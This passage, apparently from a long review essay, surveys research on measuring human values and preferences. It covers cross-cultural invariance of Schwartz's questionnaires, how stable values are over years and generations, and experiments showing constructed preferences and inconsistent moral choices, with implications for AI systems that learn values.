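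With only two items, the answers can't show which item is biased. The item about the state may understate how much people in the second country care about security, or they may care less about it and the item about neighbourhoods may overstate how much they do. A third and fourth item would help to show which is wrong. Many researchers therefore accept partial invariance, which requires at least two items per value to work the same way in every group. But no number of items would reveal a shift that affected them all equally. If people in one country rated every security item 0.4 lower out of modesty, researchers using the test would mistake this for a real difference in values.

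### How Schwartz's questionnaires did

Davidov and colleagues ran these tests on the European Social Survey's 21 items, using answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries. When they analysed each country separately, they could distinguish between five and eight values. For all 20 countries together, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, leaving seven values. The last merger loses the difference between caring about one's friends and caring about strangers. The seven-value model scored .91 for configural invariance, above the usual .90 threshold for fit, after they allowed four items to count towards a second value too. The score was still .91 with equal loadings but fell to .82 with equal intercepts, so they concluded that nobody should use these data to compare all seven averages across all 20 countries.

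Results were better for some pairs of countries. For Denmark and Spain, the model fitted acceptably once five of the 21 items were allowed to have different intercepts. On this basis, people in Spain rated security 0.91 of a point higher than people in Denmark did, and hedonism 0.40 of a point lower. The false gap in the imaginary example is as large as this difference in hedonism.

They also rejected the idea that the values relate to one another equally strongly in every country. The order of the values around Schwartz's circle may be the same everywhere, but how sharply two values conflict seems to depend on where people live. This matters because a learning system has to recover how people trade values off as well as which values they have.

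Some of the trouble arises because the questionnaire is short. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave a 40-item version to 1,204 students in Poland and Germany, then repeated the analysis with a subset of 21 items that matched the European Social Survey's as closely as possible. The full version reached partial scalar invariance for nine of the ten values, and the subset reached it for seven. This was an easy test, because the participants were educated young people in neighbouring countries.

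The next questionnaire measured the 19 narrower values. Among 3,011 people in eight countries, ten of the 19 had scalar invariance by the usual standard, which requires loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across countries. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* argues that this standard may be too strict. Its test lets loadings and intercepts differ a little between countries, as long as the differences average zero and have a small variance. By this test, all 19 values had scalar invariance.

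The data were the same, so the change from ten to 19 came entirely from the looser standard. It is good news only if the extra variation this standard allows is harmless. In the simulations cited to support it, variances of 0.01 or 0.05 in the differences did not bias researchers' conclusions. But a variance of 0.05 is a standard deviation of about 0.22, so differences of 0.4 between two countries' intercepts would not be unusual. That could matter to someone studying a gap of 0.1 between national averages. According to the paper, more simulations are needed before anyone settles how much variation to allow. The participants were volunteers, and women made up between 58% and 77% of each sample.

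*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) reports the largest test of the 19 values, with 53,472 people and 32 language versions. A revised questionnaire measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups, but it often measured the other two poorly. Almost all the values had configural and metric invariance, and across the groups as a whole the values fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. This is strong evidence that the same distinctions between values make sense to people in many places. Metric invariance also lets researchers compare how each value relates to other things, such as whether people who value tradition are more religious in both Peru and Poland. But it is not enough to show that Peruvians value tradition more than Poles do.

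The evidence from China is more mixed. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier reanalysis in which five of six Chinese samples fitted the theory relatively poorly, though a later sample of 10,652 students supported the circle. In their study, 9,590 participants completed the revised questionnaire between June 2023 and May 2024. The circle broadly matched the theory, with some values out of place. Scores were least reliable for humility, face and the dependability part of benevolence. Face and humility were late additions to the list, so its finest divisions are among the hardest to measure, at least in this sample. More than half of the participants were between 11 and 17 years old, and only 91 were over 50.

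Questionnaires other than Schwartz's have these problems too. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications on measures of personality, values and beliefs and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. They rated the 21-item values questionnaire as acceptable, with partial scalar invariance, but warn against drawing conclusions about differences in average levels between cultures. Even a single word can cause problems. They give the example of "talkative", which is a sign of extraversion in English personality tests but can carry a negative meaning when translated into Portuguese, Samoan or German.

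### A shared order of priorities

Although the size of a difference between two countries is doubtful, researchers can still ask whether people in both rank the values similarly. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared these rankings across 63 nations. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 school teachers from 56 and about 19,000 students from 54. In the 13 general samples, benevolence ranked first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism (tied), security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Teachers and students also ranked benevolence first and power last.

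They then correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages for all the other nations. The typical correlation was about .9 in all three sets of samples. African samples were the main exception, at .80 for teachers and .73 for students. Black African teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, and students in Fiji and the Philippines showed much the same pattern. African samples correlated at .92 or more with one another, so their difference from other nations looks like a second common ordering rather than random disagreement.

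The Chinese results also differ from the general pattern. Wang and colleagues found that societal security came first among the 19 values, although two kinds of power came last, as usual. In an earlier Chinese study that they cite, obedience to rules came first. People in different cultures may agree more about which values matter least than about which matter most.

Item wording could also affect the order, since a value will rank higher if its items sound more attractive. Schwartz and Bardi checked this by randomly splitting each value's items into two halves and comparing the orders the halves produced. Over 20 splits, the average correlation was .82 after a correction for length. Changing the items moves values up or down a place or two but leaves the order largely the same.

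Respondents may also give the answers they think are respectable. Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ordering of values by what societies need to teach their members. Groups cannot survive without cooperation, so parents and teachers everywhere praise helpfulness and discourage the pursuit of power. On this account, the ordering also reflects what people across cultures consider respectable to value. Schwartz and Bardi reply that people who tend to present themselves favourably do not consistently rate the popular values higher. That would rule out a bias that is stronger in some people than in others, but it would not detect one that everyone has to the same degree.

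Even if the ordering is genuine, it is an ordering of averages, and averages can agree even when individuals differ. Teachers' and students' averages correlated at .93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, benevolence also ranked highest on average and power lowest, but the average rank of benevolence was only 3.6. If everyone had put it first, it would have been 1. Ranking and best-worst scaling also produced nearly identical average orders, even though many individuals could not reproduce their own order a few minutes later.

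### Differences between neighbours and differences between nations

People's values vary more within countries than between them. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three large data sets, each of which measured values differently. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others used representative samples from 19 and 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement between countries. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite an estimate that country explains, on average, between 2% and 12% of the differences in individuals' values.

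An example with two countries of equal size, in which scores follow a bell curve, shows how small this is. If country explained 12% of the variation, a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other about 70% of the time. If it explained 2%, the figure would be 58%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Measurement error makes the share of variation that lies between countries look smaller than it is, because noise in individual answers counts as variation within countries. If a score had a reliability of 0.52, a country effect of 12% of the total variation would be about 23% of the variation that isn't noise. Differences in how people in each country interpret the items could raise or lower the estimate. But even at 23%, most of the real variation would be among people in the same country.

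This only partly supports the claim that people share values. It suggests that a system trained in Norway might not be much worse at predicting priorities in Portugal, but only because it would already be wrong about many Norwegians. If Ruth's neighbour ranks achievement first and Ruth ranks it eighth, learning the British average accurately won't help a machine serve both of them.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

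Anthropological records offer evidence that doesn't depend on questionnaires. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality consists of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify these problems and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property.

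*Is it good to cooperate?* looked for seven cooperative behaviours in ethnographic records of 60 societies and noted whether people considered them good or bad. The judgements were uniformly positive, and most of the behaviours appeared in most of the societies, equally often in every region of the world. Quartz's *An Oxford researcher says there are seven moral rules that unite humanity* puts the share of positive judgements at 99.9%.

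This agreement is impressive, partly because the records include societies that no values survey has reached. But it concerns approval, and people who approve of all seven behaviours can still disagree about what to do when two of them conflict. A man whose brother has stolen a neighbour's goat, for example, has to choose between helping his family and respecting property. In a summary of the work, *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, the researchers write that the societies seemed to them to rank the seven differently, as their theory predicts, but they had not measured the rankings. The search was also limited in the same way as a values inventory, because it could find only the behaviours already on its list.

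### One value, different acts

People who rank a value equally highly may still disagree about what it means in practice. Hanel and colleagues point to research on Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less strongly. To study such differences, the researchers asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value mattered and what people did in them. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, and each participant wrote about four.

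Some answers depended on the country. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians. For creativity, 57% of British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of Indians. But these were the only two large differences among the common examples, because people in the same country seldom agreed either. At least half of a country's participants gave the same example in only seven cases in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India. The Indian answers were hard to interpret, possibly because participants had to write them in English, so the researchers left India out of their next study.

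In that study, 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom read short examples and chose which of six values each one promoted. Brazilian students reliably picked the intended value for 94 of 138 examples, and British students did so for 110 of 137. Most examples made sense in both countries, including some that only the other country's students had come up with. People in different countries may therefore associate different acts with a value but still recognise the value in each other's examples.

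Students in different countries linked a few examples to very different values. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of the British students chose freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline. Schwartz's theory places those two values on opposing sides of its circle. Buying organic food suggested wealth to 61% of the British students and 6% of the Brazilians.

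A machine that infers values from behaviour has to judge which values each act expresses. If it learned in Cardiff which values lead people to buy organic vegetables, it might draw the wrong conclusion about buyers in João Pessoa, even though people in both cities hold the same values and rank them alike. It would have to learn the link between acts and values locally. Answers also varied within each country, which suggests that even a country may be too large an area for learning a single set of links.

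### Who is missing

The samples over-represent people who are easy for universities to find. For most nations, Schwartz and Bardi sampled only teachers and students, who have more schooling than their compatriots. Some of the 13 general samples were narrow too. The Dutch one included only employed men, the South African one only employed White people in Midrand, and the Chinese one only factory workers in Shanghai. The European Social Survey drew probability samples, but only from European countries and Israel, and it left out children under 15 and people living in institutions. The Brazilian and Indian students who described acts for each value were mostly upper-middle class.

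Schwartz's original inventory asks people to rate abstract nouns numerically, a task that Schwartz and Bardi accept is unsuitable for part of the world's population. In six of their samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, several of the ten values didn't separate from one another. This makes the African exception harder to interpret, because poor measurement would also lower the correlation with the rest of the world. Schwartz and Bardi think poor measurement explains part of the gap, but not the consistent preference for conformity.

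Schwartz later developed the format based on short descriptions of people, partly to reach respondents whom the abstract task didn't suit. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues report in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values* that it produced roughly the predicted structure among 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, as well as in representative samples from South Africa and Italy. At least some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from the questionnaire used rather than from a different set of values. The newer format still requires respondents who can answer a written or spoken survey, which excludes infants and people with severe dementia. For them, behaviour may be the only evidence.

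## How stable values are over years and generations

A machine that learns someone's priorities this year will act on them later, so it matters how long a ranking of values lasts. Panel studies can measure this, unlike retests a few minutes apart, because researchers question the same people again over many years. Each answer still contains the noise that limits a questionnaire's reliability.

### Three kinds of stability

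Researchers report stability in three ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores on one value at two times. It is high if the people who cared most about security in 2008 still care more about it than others do in 2020. Profile stability is the correlation between one person's whole ordering of values at two times. The third measure is the change in a group's average score, which shows whether the group has come to rate a value higher or lower.

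Any of these kinds of stability can hold while another fails. Suppose every nurse on Ruth's ward had a child in the same year and raised her rating of security by one point. The average would rise, but the rank-order correlation for security would be 1, because the nurses would stay in the same order. If security also rose above three other values for each nurse, all their profiles would change too. If instead Ruth's rating of achievement fell and a colleague's rose by the same amount, the average would stay the same and the rank-order correlation would fall. And if all the nurses put benevolence first and power last, and differed only slightly in how strongly they held each, small shifts could change who scores highest on benevolence while leaving each nurse's own ordering of values almost intact.

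An assistant that serves one person depends mainly on the stability of that person's value profile, while a change in average values matters more for a system trained on pooled answers.

### The same Dutch people for 12 years

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) used an internet panel drawn from the Dutch population register. They analysed the 1,599 members who answered the values questions in all seven rounds between 2008 and 2020. These participants were aged 16 to 84 at the start. They rated Rokeach's items, which the researchers grouped into nine of Schwartz's ten values (all except tradition) and then centred.

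Rank-order correlations between successive rounds, one to three years apart, averaged 0.53. Over the full 12 years they averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. The figure for power may be low partly because the researchers measured it with only one question.

The median profile stability over 12 years was 0.70. With nine values and no ties, this corresponds to a typical value moving about two places in the ranking. A quarter of people scored above 0.84 and a quarter below 0.47, and one person's ordering almost reversed. Some of the 0.70 reflects an order that most people share. Since the Dutch tend to put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, one person's answers from 2008 would probably correlate positively with a stranger's from 2020.

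The averages for hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change in any generation. But the 12-year rank-order correlation for hedonism was only 0.43, so individuals' scores can change a lot (or be noisy) even when the average stays the same.

Stability was lowest among Millennials, defined as people born between 1980 and 1992. Their 12-year rank-order correlations averaged 0.34, compared with 0.47 for baby boomers, and their correlation for benevolence was 0.25. Their median profile stability was 0.51, compared with 0.72 for baby boomers. The Millennial figures come from only 106 people, who were 21 on average when the study began. The next 12 years often include a first job, a lasting relationship and a first child, so their youth may explain the result better than their generation does.

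Only 24% of the 6,700 people who answered the values questions in 2008 made it into the final sample, and they were older and slightly better educated than the rest. People who keep filling in the same survey for 12 years may also lead more settled lives, which would make values look more stable than they are.

### Correcting for measurement error

Noise lowers all these correlations. If a questionnaire is equally reliable on both occasions and its errors on the two occasions are unrelated, then

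observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

To work out the true correlation, we need to know the reliability. One way to estimate it is to assume that between 2008 and 2009 nobody's values changed relative to anyone else's. The correlation for that year, 0.532, would then reflect error alone, and the true stability over 12 years would be

0.441 / 0.532 ≈ 0.83

This is much more reassuring than 0.44, but the assumption may overstate stability. It counts any real change during the first year as error, which makes the questionnaire look less reliable than it is and the correction too large. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite other research in which retest correlations averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. If the Dutch questionnaire were as reliable as the six-week figure implies, its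 correction would be much smaller. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from internal consistency, ranged from 0.62 to 0.78 and averaged about 0.69 for the seven values that Leijen and colleagues measured with more than one question.

| Basis for the estimate | Assumed reliability | Corrected 12-year stability |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch correlation over one year | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Average alpha in the Dutch panel | 0.69 | 0.64 |
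| Six-week retests in other research | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The Dutch data give some support to the higher figure. The correlation was 0.532 over the one-year gap from 2008 to 2009, and 0.525 over each of the two three-year gaps. If people drifted steadily away from their earlier values, tripling the gap should have lowered the correlation noticeably. If true scores drift at the same slow rate every year, the one-year and 12-year correlations imply a reliability of 0.54 and a true 12-year stability of 0.81.

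The six-week retests needn't contradict this. After a bereavement or a bad spell at work, for example, a person's values may shift for more than six weeks but return to where they were within a year or so. A learner could average out these temporary shifts by asking several times over a few years, but it would have to keep updating its picture of the person to track lasting drift.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the same panel with less strict entry requirements, which gave them 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who answered three times on average. They found that about half the variation in most values was between the same person's answers in different years. Some of this variation is measurement error rather than real change in what people value. Steady upward or downward trends, estimated separately for each person, explained only about 1% to 2% of the variation. Many people answered too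 few times to show much of a trend, but the small figure is consistent with values drifting slowly, with much more of the variation coming from measurement error and temporary changes.

### Growing older or being born later

Older people tend to rate conservation values higher and openness to change lower than younger people do. This may be because people's values change as they age, or because older people grew up in different conditions. A learning system could use the values of today's 60-year-olds to help predict what a younger person will value at 60 if ageing explains the difference, but not if year of birth does.

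Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the differences between age groups in the Dutch panel to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu, analysing the same panel, attribute most of them to age. More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. A person's age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, so nobody can separate the effects of ageing, generation and historical events without making an assumption about one of them. Both teams find that values change fastest in early adulthood and that later generations care more about hedonism.

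Longer panels from Germany show the same slowing with age. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. They also analysed general-population survey data from 1990 to 2016 for 7,833 people with similar birth years who had lived in West Germany in 1989. Only 22% of these people gave answers spanning the whole period.

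In the general sample, answers that people gave two years apart in their early twenties had correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 across the four higher-order groups of values. By their forties, the correlations were 0.56 to 0.72, even though the gap between answers had grown to four years. Among the activists, the correlations for openness to change rose from 0.55 to 0.67 over the study, but those for conservation fell from 0.69 to 0.54.

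Average ratings also changed. In the general sample, conservation rose from about 3.1 to 3.5 on a four-point scale, while openness to change fell by about 0.4. Self-enhancement also fell, and its opposite, self-transcendence, rose slightly. The researchers used uncentred ratings, so centring can't have produced these opposite changes. But they measured conservation in the general sample with two questions, about having a happy partnership and having children. People who rate these higher at 45 than at 21 may simply have started families.

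The activists' results help here, because their questionnaire asked about social order, politeness and respect for tradition. Their average score for conservation also rose, by half a point on a nine-point scale. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties but then returned to its starting level. A three-year study of them at 30 would have suggested a lasting decline.

### Strongly held values and personality traits

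People may change their minor values more readily than the ones they care about most. To test this, in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) had 2,875 Australians complete a best-worst task on 20 narrow values in 2017 and again in 2019. They then used quantile correlations to estimate how closely the two sets of scores track each other at different levels of importance.

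Most of the values were more stable when they were more important to people. For power over resources, the correlation was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. For achievement, it rose from 0.33 to 0.90. The researchers suggest that people act more often on the values they hold strongly, and that acting on a value reinforces it.

The clearest exceptions were the two kinds of benevolence, caring for others and being dependable. For each, the correlation was 0.50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentile. Security did not follow the pattern consistently either. This limits how useful the result is to a learning system, because benevolence and security were the most important values in the sample overall. Lake and colleagues suspect that social norms lead people to act on these values however much they care about them.

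The scoring may also exaggerate the pattern. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, and a value that someone picked as most and least important equally often scored 1. Most of the scale is therefore above the neutral point, so the same inconsistency in someone's choices shifts a high score more than a low one. This alone can make quantile correlations rise with importance. In a separate check, the researchers compared best-worst scores with ordinary ratings and again found closer agreement for more important values, which suggests that the scoring doesn't fully explain the pattern.

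Of these Australians, 2,424 also completed a personality questionnaire in both years. The 15 traits it measured, such as sociability and anxiety, had an average correlation of 0.75 over the two years, compared with 0.55 for values. At the 80th percentile, the averages were almost the same, at 0.74 for traits and 0.77 for values. Stronger traits were not more stable, and most traits were slightly less stable at high levels than in the middle. The trait questionnaire may be more reliable than the values one, which could explain part of the overall gap. Even so, a system could probably predict someone's sociability in two years' time better than how much they will care about status.

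### Events and crises

Going to university, becoming a parent, migrating and living through a war are among the transitions that can shift adults' values, according to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of research on value change by Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022). But the effect of an event is hard to isolate when people choose whether to go through it. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees, which found signs that people select themselves into such settings and then further develop the values they already held. Comparing migrants with people who stayed at home would raise the same problem.

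War, terrorism and recession come closer to a natural experiment, because they affect people regardless of their values. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (Tobita, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of such events. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis gave more importance to tradition, power and security, and less to benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. Among young people in 16 European countries, the 2008 financial crisis raised the importance of security, tradition and benevolence and lowered that of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, but where countries spent little on social security, power and achievement gained importance instead.

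Some of these shifts are brief. Finnish adolescents rated security higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but soon returned to their earlier level. The German study *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* describes research by Bojanowska and colleagues on Polish adults during the first lockdown. Two weeks in, people gave more importance to security, caring for those close to them and avoiding upsetting others, but these increases had disappeared by the fourth week. Increases in independent thought, obedience to rules, humility, tolerance and concern for nature remained. A system that learned people's priorities in the second week would have included some that lasted less than a month.

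### Experiments designed to change values

Experiments give better evidence of cause because researchers can randomly assign people to treatment. Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments that tried to change the importance people attach to Schwartz's values. In one, participants spent 30 minutes reading about the benefits of focusing on others, recalling times when they had helped someone, and writing an essay to persuade readers that benevolence matters. Their ratings of self-transcendence values rose by 0.53 standard deviations. In another experiment with the same method, there was still an effect of 0.43 after four weeks.

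Even slighter treatments also changed people's values. Watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild*, in which a young man abandons his comfortable life for the wilderness, raised universalism by 0.40 standard deviations and lowered conservation by 0.53. Among people familiar with both Western and Chinese culture, pictures of Western culture moved values towards personal goals and pictures of Chinese culture moved them towards social goals, by about 0.4 standard deviations. In another experiment, students saw an invented ranking of values, supposedly from their peers, and wrote about why those peers might think the top value important. The students' own rating of that value rose, and their rating of the opposite value fell.

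If half an hour can move a rating by half a standard deviation, either values are easier to change than the panels suggest or the ratings reflect something else. Someone who has just written an essay in praise of benevolence may rate it higher because the arguments are fresh, or because the purpose of the exercise is obvious. Measuring again weeks or months later could help separate these possibilities, but only two of the 25 experiments included such a follow-up. The four-week result is therefore the most interesting of those above, though it comes from a single research team. Most participants were university students, an age group whose values are changing anyway.

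### Whole societies over four decades

Societies can also move apart in their values. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and measured how widely these averages varied between countries in each round of the survey.

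The spread increased for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94% for prostitution, by 61% for euthanasia and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The other three of the seven most divergent topics were divorce, suicide and abortion. When Australians first answered, 39% named obedience as an important quality, compared with 32% of Pakistanis. By the most recent surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

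Part of the growing spread could have arisen because more varied countries joined the survey, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries had also grown more different from one another by the 2000s, but the differences did not change significantly between then and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and the link between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 to 0.35 over the whole period.

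Most of the topics on which views diverged furthest concern particular acts, such as divorce, rather than broad goals, so the divergence is compatible with the similar value rankings that Schwartz and Bardi found across nations. Each round of the survey samples different people, so we can't tell from it whether individuals changed their minds or new generations replaced old ones.

### Changing priorities on a fixed list

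Tobita and colleagues interviewed 60 residents of Saint-Louis, Senegal, in 2018, before the pandemic, and 200 in 2022, after it. Most were women who cooked or bought food for their households. In both years, the interviewees completed a best-worst task with 11 values, which gave each value an average score between −1 and 1.

| Value | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 0.38 | 0.28 |
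| Universalism | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Self-direction | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Achievement | −0.34 | −0.12 |
| Power | −0.60 | −0.16 |

Tradition ranked first in both surveys, but power, which the questionnaire described as being rich and owning expensive things, rose from last place to eighth. Tobita and colleagues link the change to economic hardship because daily spending per person was a fifth lower in the second survey. Their samples can't establish this, because the two surveys questioned different people, covered different parts of the city, and included different proportions of people without schooling (18% in 2018 and 29% in 2022). As with centred scores, a large rise in rank for power and achievement also pushes other values down.

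If the shift was real, it did not require people in Saint-Louis to acquire or abandon any value. In 2018 they recognised wealth as a goal but ranked it last of the 11 values. Four years later, when they had less money, they ranked it above adventure, pleasure and independence. The overall ranking stayed broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.84 between the average orders in the two years.

There is some direct evidence that the list of values itself lasts. In the Dutch panel, Smallenbroek and Stanciu tested the values measured by at least three questions and found that the questions related to those values in the same way every year. People came to rate universalism higher, with no sign that the meaning of the questions had changed. But, as with any inventory, people who came to care about something that no question mentioned had no way to report it.

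## What experiments show about asking people what they prefer

Machines usually learn from people's answers to narrower questions than those in a values questionnaire, such as which of two chatbot responses they prefer. Many psychologists think that people often have no such preference until someone asks. On this view, people form one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and these might differ with the wording of the question or the day. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

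This claim is compatible with lasting values. Ruth may have cared about her son and about money for years without working out how much overtime pay would make up for missing a school play. When her manager asks, she has to work it out. To test whether people construct preferences when asked, experimenters ask for the same preference in two ways, or on two occasions. If people were reporting a stored ranking, their answers should match, apart from occasional mistakes.

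### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic mismatch between people's choices and the prices they state in 1971. In a typical experiment, people choose between a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. They also state, for each bet separately, the sum of money that would be just as good. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, while far fewer do the opposite. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced this reversal and found a similar one for delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher present value on the later one.

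In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) assembled 323 earlier experiments that made this comparison and 424 more from two recent papers. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people favoured the safer option more often when they chose between the options than when they put values on them. The pattern is therefore real, but it may not show that anyone's preference changed.

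Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer the safer bet. All 60 choose it, but because they find pricing difficult, only 33 price it higher. The other 40 prefer the riskier bet. They all price it higher, but 18 choose the safer one by mistake. In total, 78 people choose the safer bet and only 33 price it higher, although nobody's preference changed. This example is contrived, because the two groups make their mistakes at different tasks. But even under the strictest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues made about people's errors, stable preferences are compatible with half of all possible pairs of percentages for choosing the safer bet and pricing it higher. Under those assumptions, 80% to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences.

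But a test that permits half of all possible results will miss many failures. The 424 recent experiments recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. Assuming that preferences and errors follow bell curves and are independent of each other, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest, and the direction varied with whether the risky option had two possible outcomes or three. They warn that a rejection could mean that the assumption about errors is wrong. If the assumption is right, a learner can't correct for the method of asking with one standard adjustment for caution.

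### Wording, and answers without opinions

Framing experiments change the wording of a question but not the method of asking. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although both descriptions give the same information. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a standard example of a constructed preference, since people seem to build their answer around whichever outcome the wording makes prominent.

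In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers correlated only weakly on several issues. Many answers looked essentially random. He inferred that these respondents had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work found that the distribution of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

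A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, contains some information about a person, because it draws on considerations they care about. It can be impossible to tell from a single answer which of the two a person has given, and a learner that treats both as evidence of values will partly fit noise.

### The same kidney patients, ten times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer to a moral question on different days. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of these pairs but expected disagreement on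 the other three. They analysed data from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

The table shows one pair of each type from the second study.

| | Clear case: A | Clear case: B | Close case: A | Close case: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
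| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

The researchers measured a person's stability on each pair of patients as the percentage of times the person chose the patient they picked more often, so the lowest possible score was 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for each clear case and between 86% and 88% for the close ones. A person with average stability who saw a close case 20 times would therefore depart from their usual answer two or three times. Some people always gave the same answer to a close case, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

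Carelessness doesn't explain much of this inconsistency. Participants had to confirm every choice and could go back, but they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds instead of six. The number of differences between the patients wasn't decisive either, because the patients in both pairs above differ on all five features.

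The best predictor of whether someone changed their answer was how close the decision was for them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used those weights to score every patient. In the close cases, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43, so people changed their answers more when their scores for the two patients were nearly equal.

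The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap is small, but it may understate how much more people resemble their past selves than they resemble strangers, because each model of a stranger used all of that person's sessions, while each model of a past self used only one. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, so more than half the disagreement between models of the same person could come from fitting them to so few answers.

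### More people and more features

The samples were small, and all the participants were laypeople deciding about fictional patients. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, also with laypeople and fictional patients. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each patient was described by eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

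Answers were again less stable when a person's weights implied a close decision. The method itself may create some of this link, because someone who answers erratically gets small weights, which make every decision look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling everybody's weights to the same overall size. People who used more features also gave less stable answers, and people who took longer to answer gave modestly less stable ones.

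Keswani and colleagues found that the 147 people with the steadiest answers, half the sample, came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Another 153 people kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave to each. Models trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this second group. The changes in weights could reflect second thoughts, passing moods or a habit of treating every case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices, even over several sessions, isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

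### Changing one's mind while explaining it

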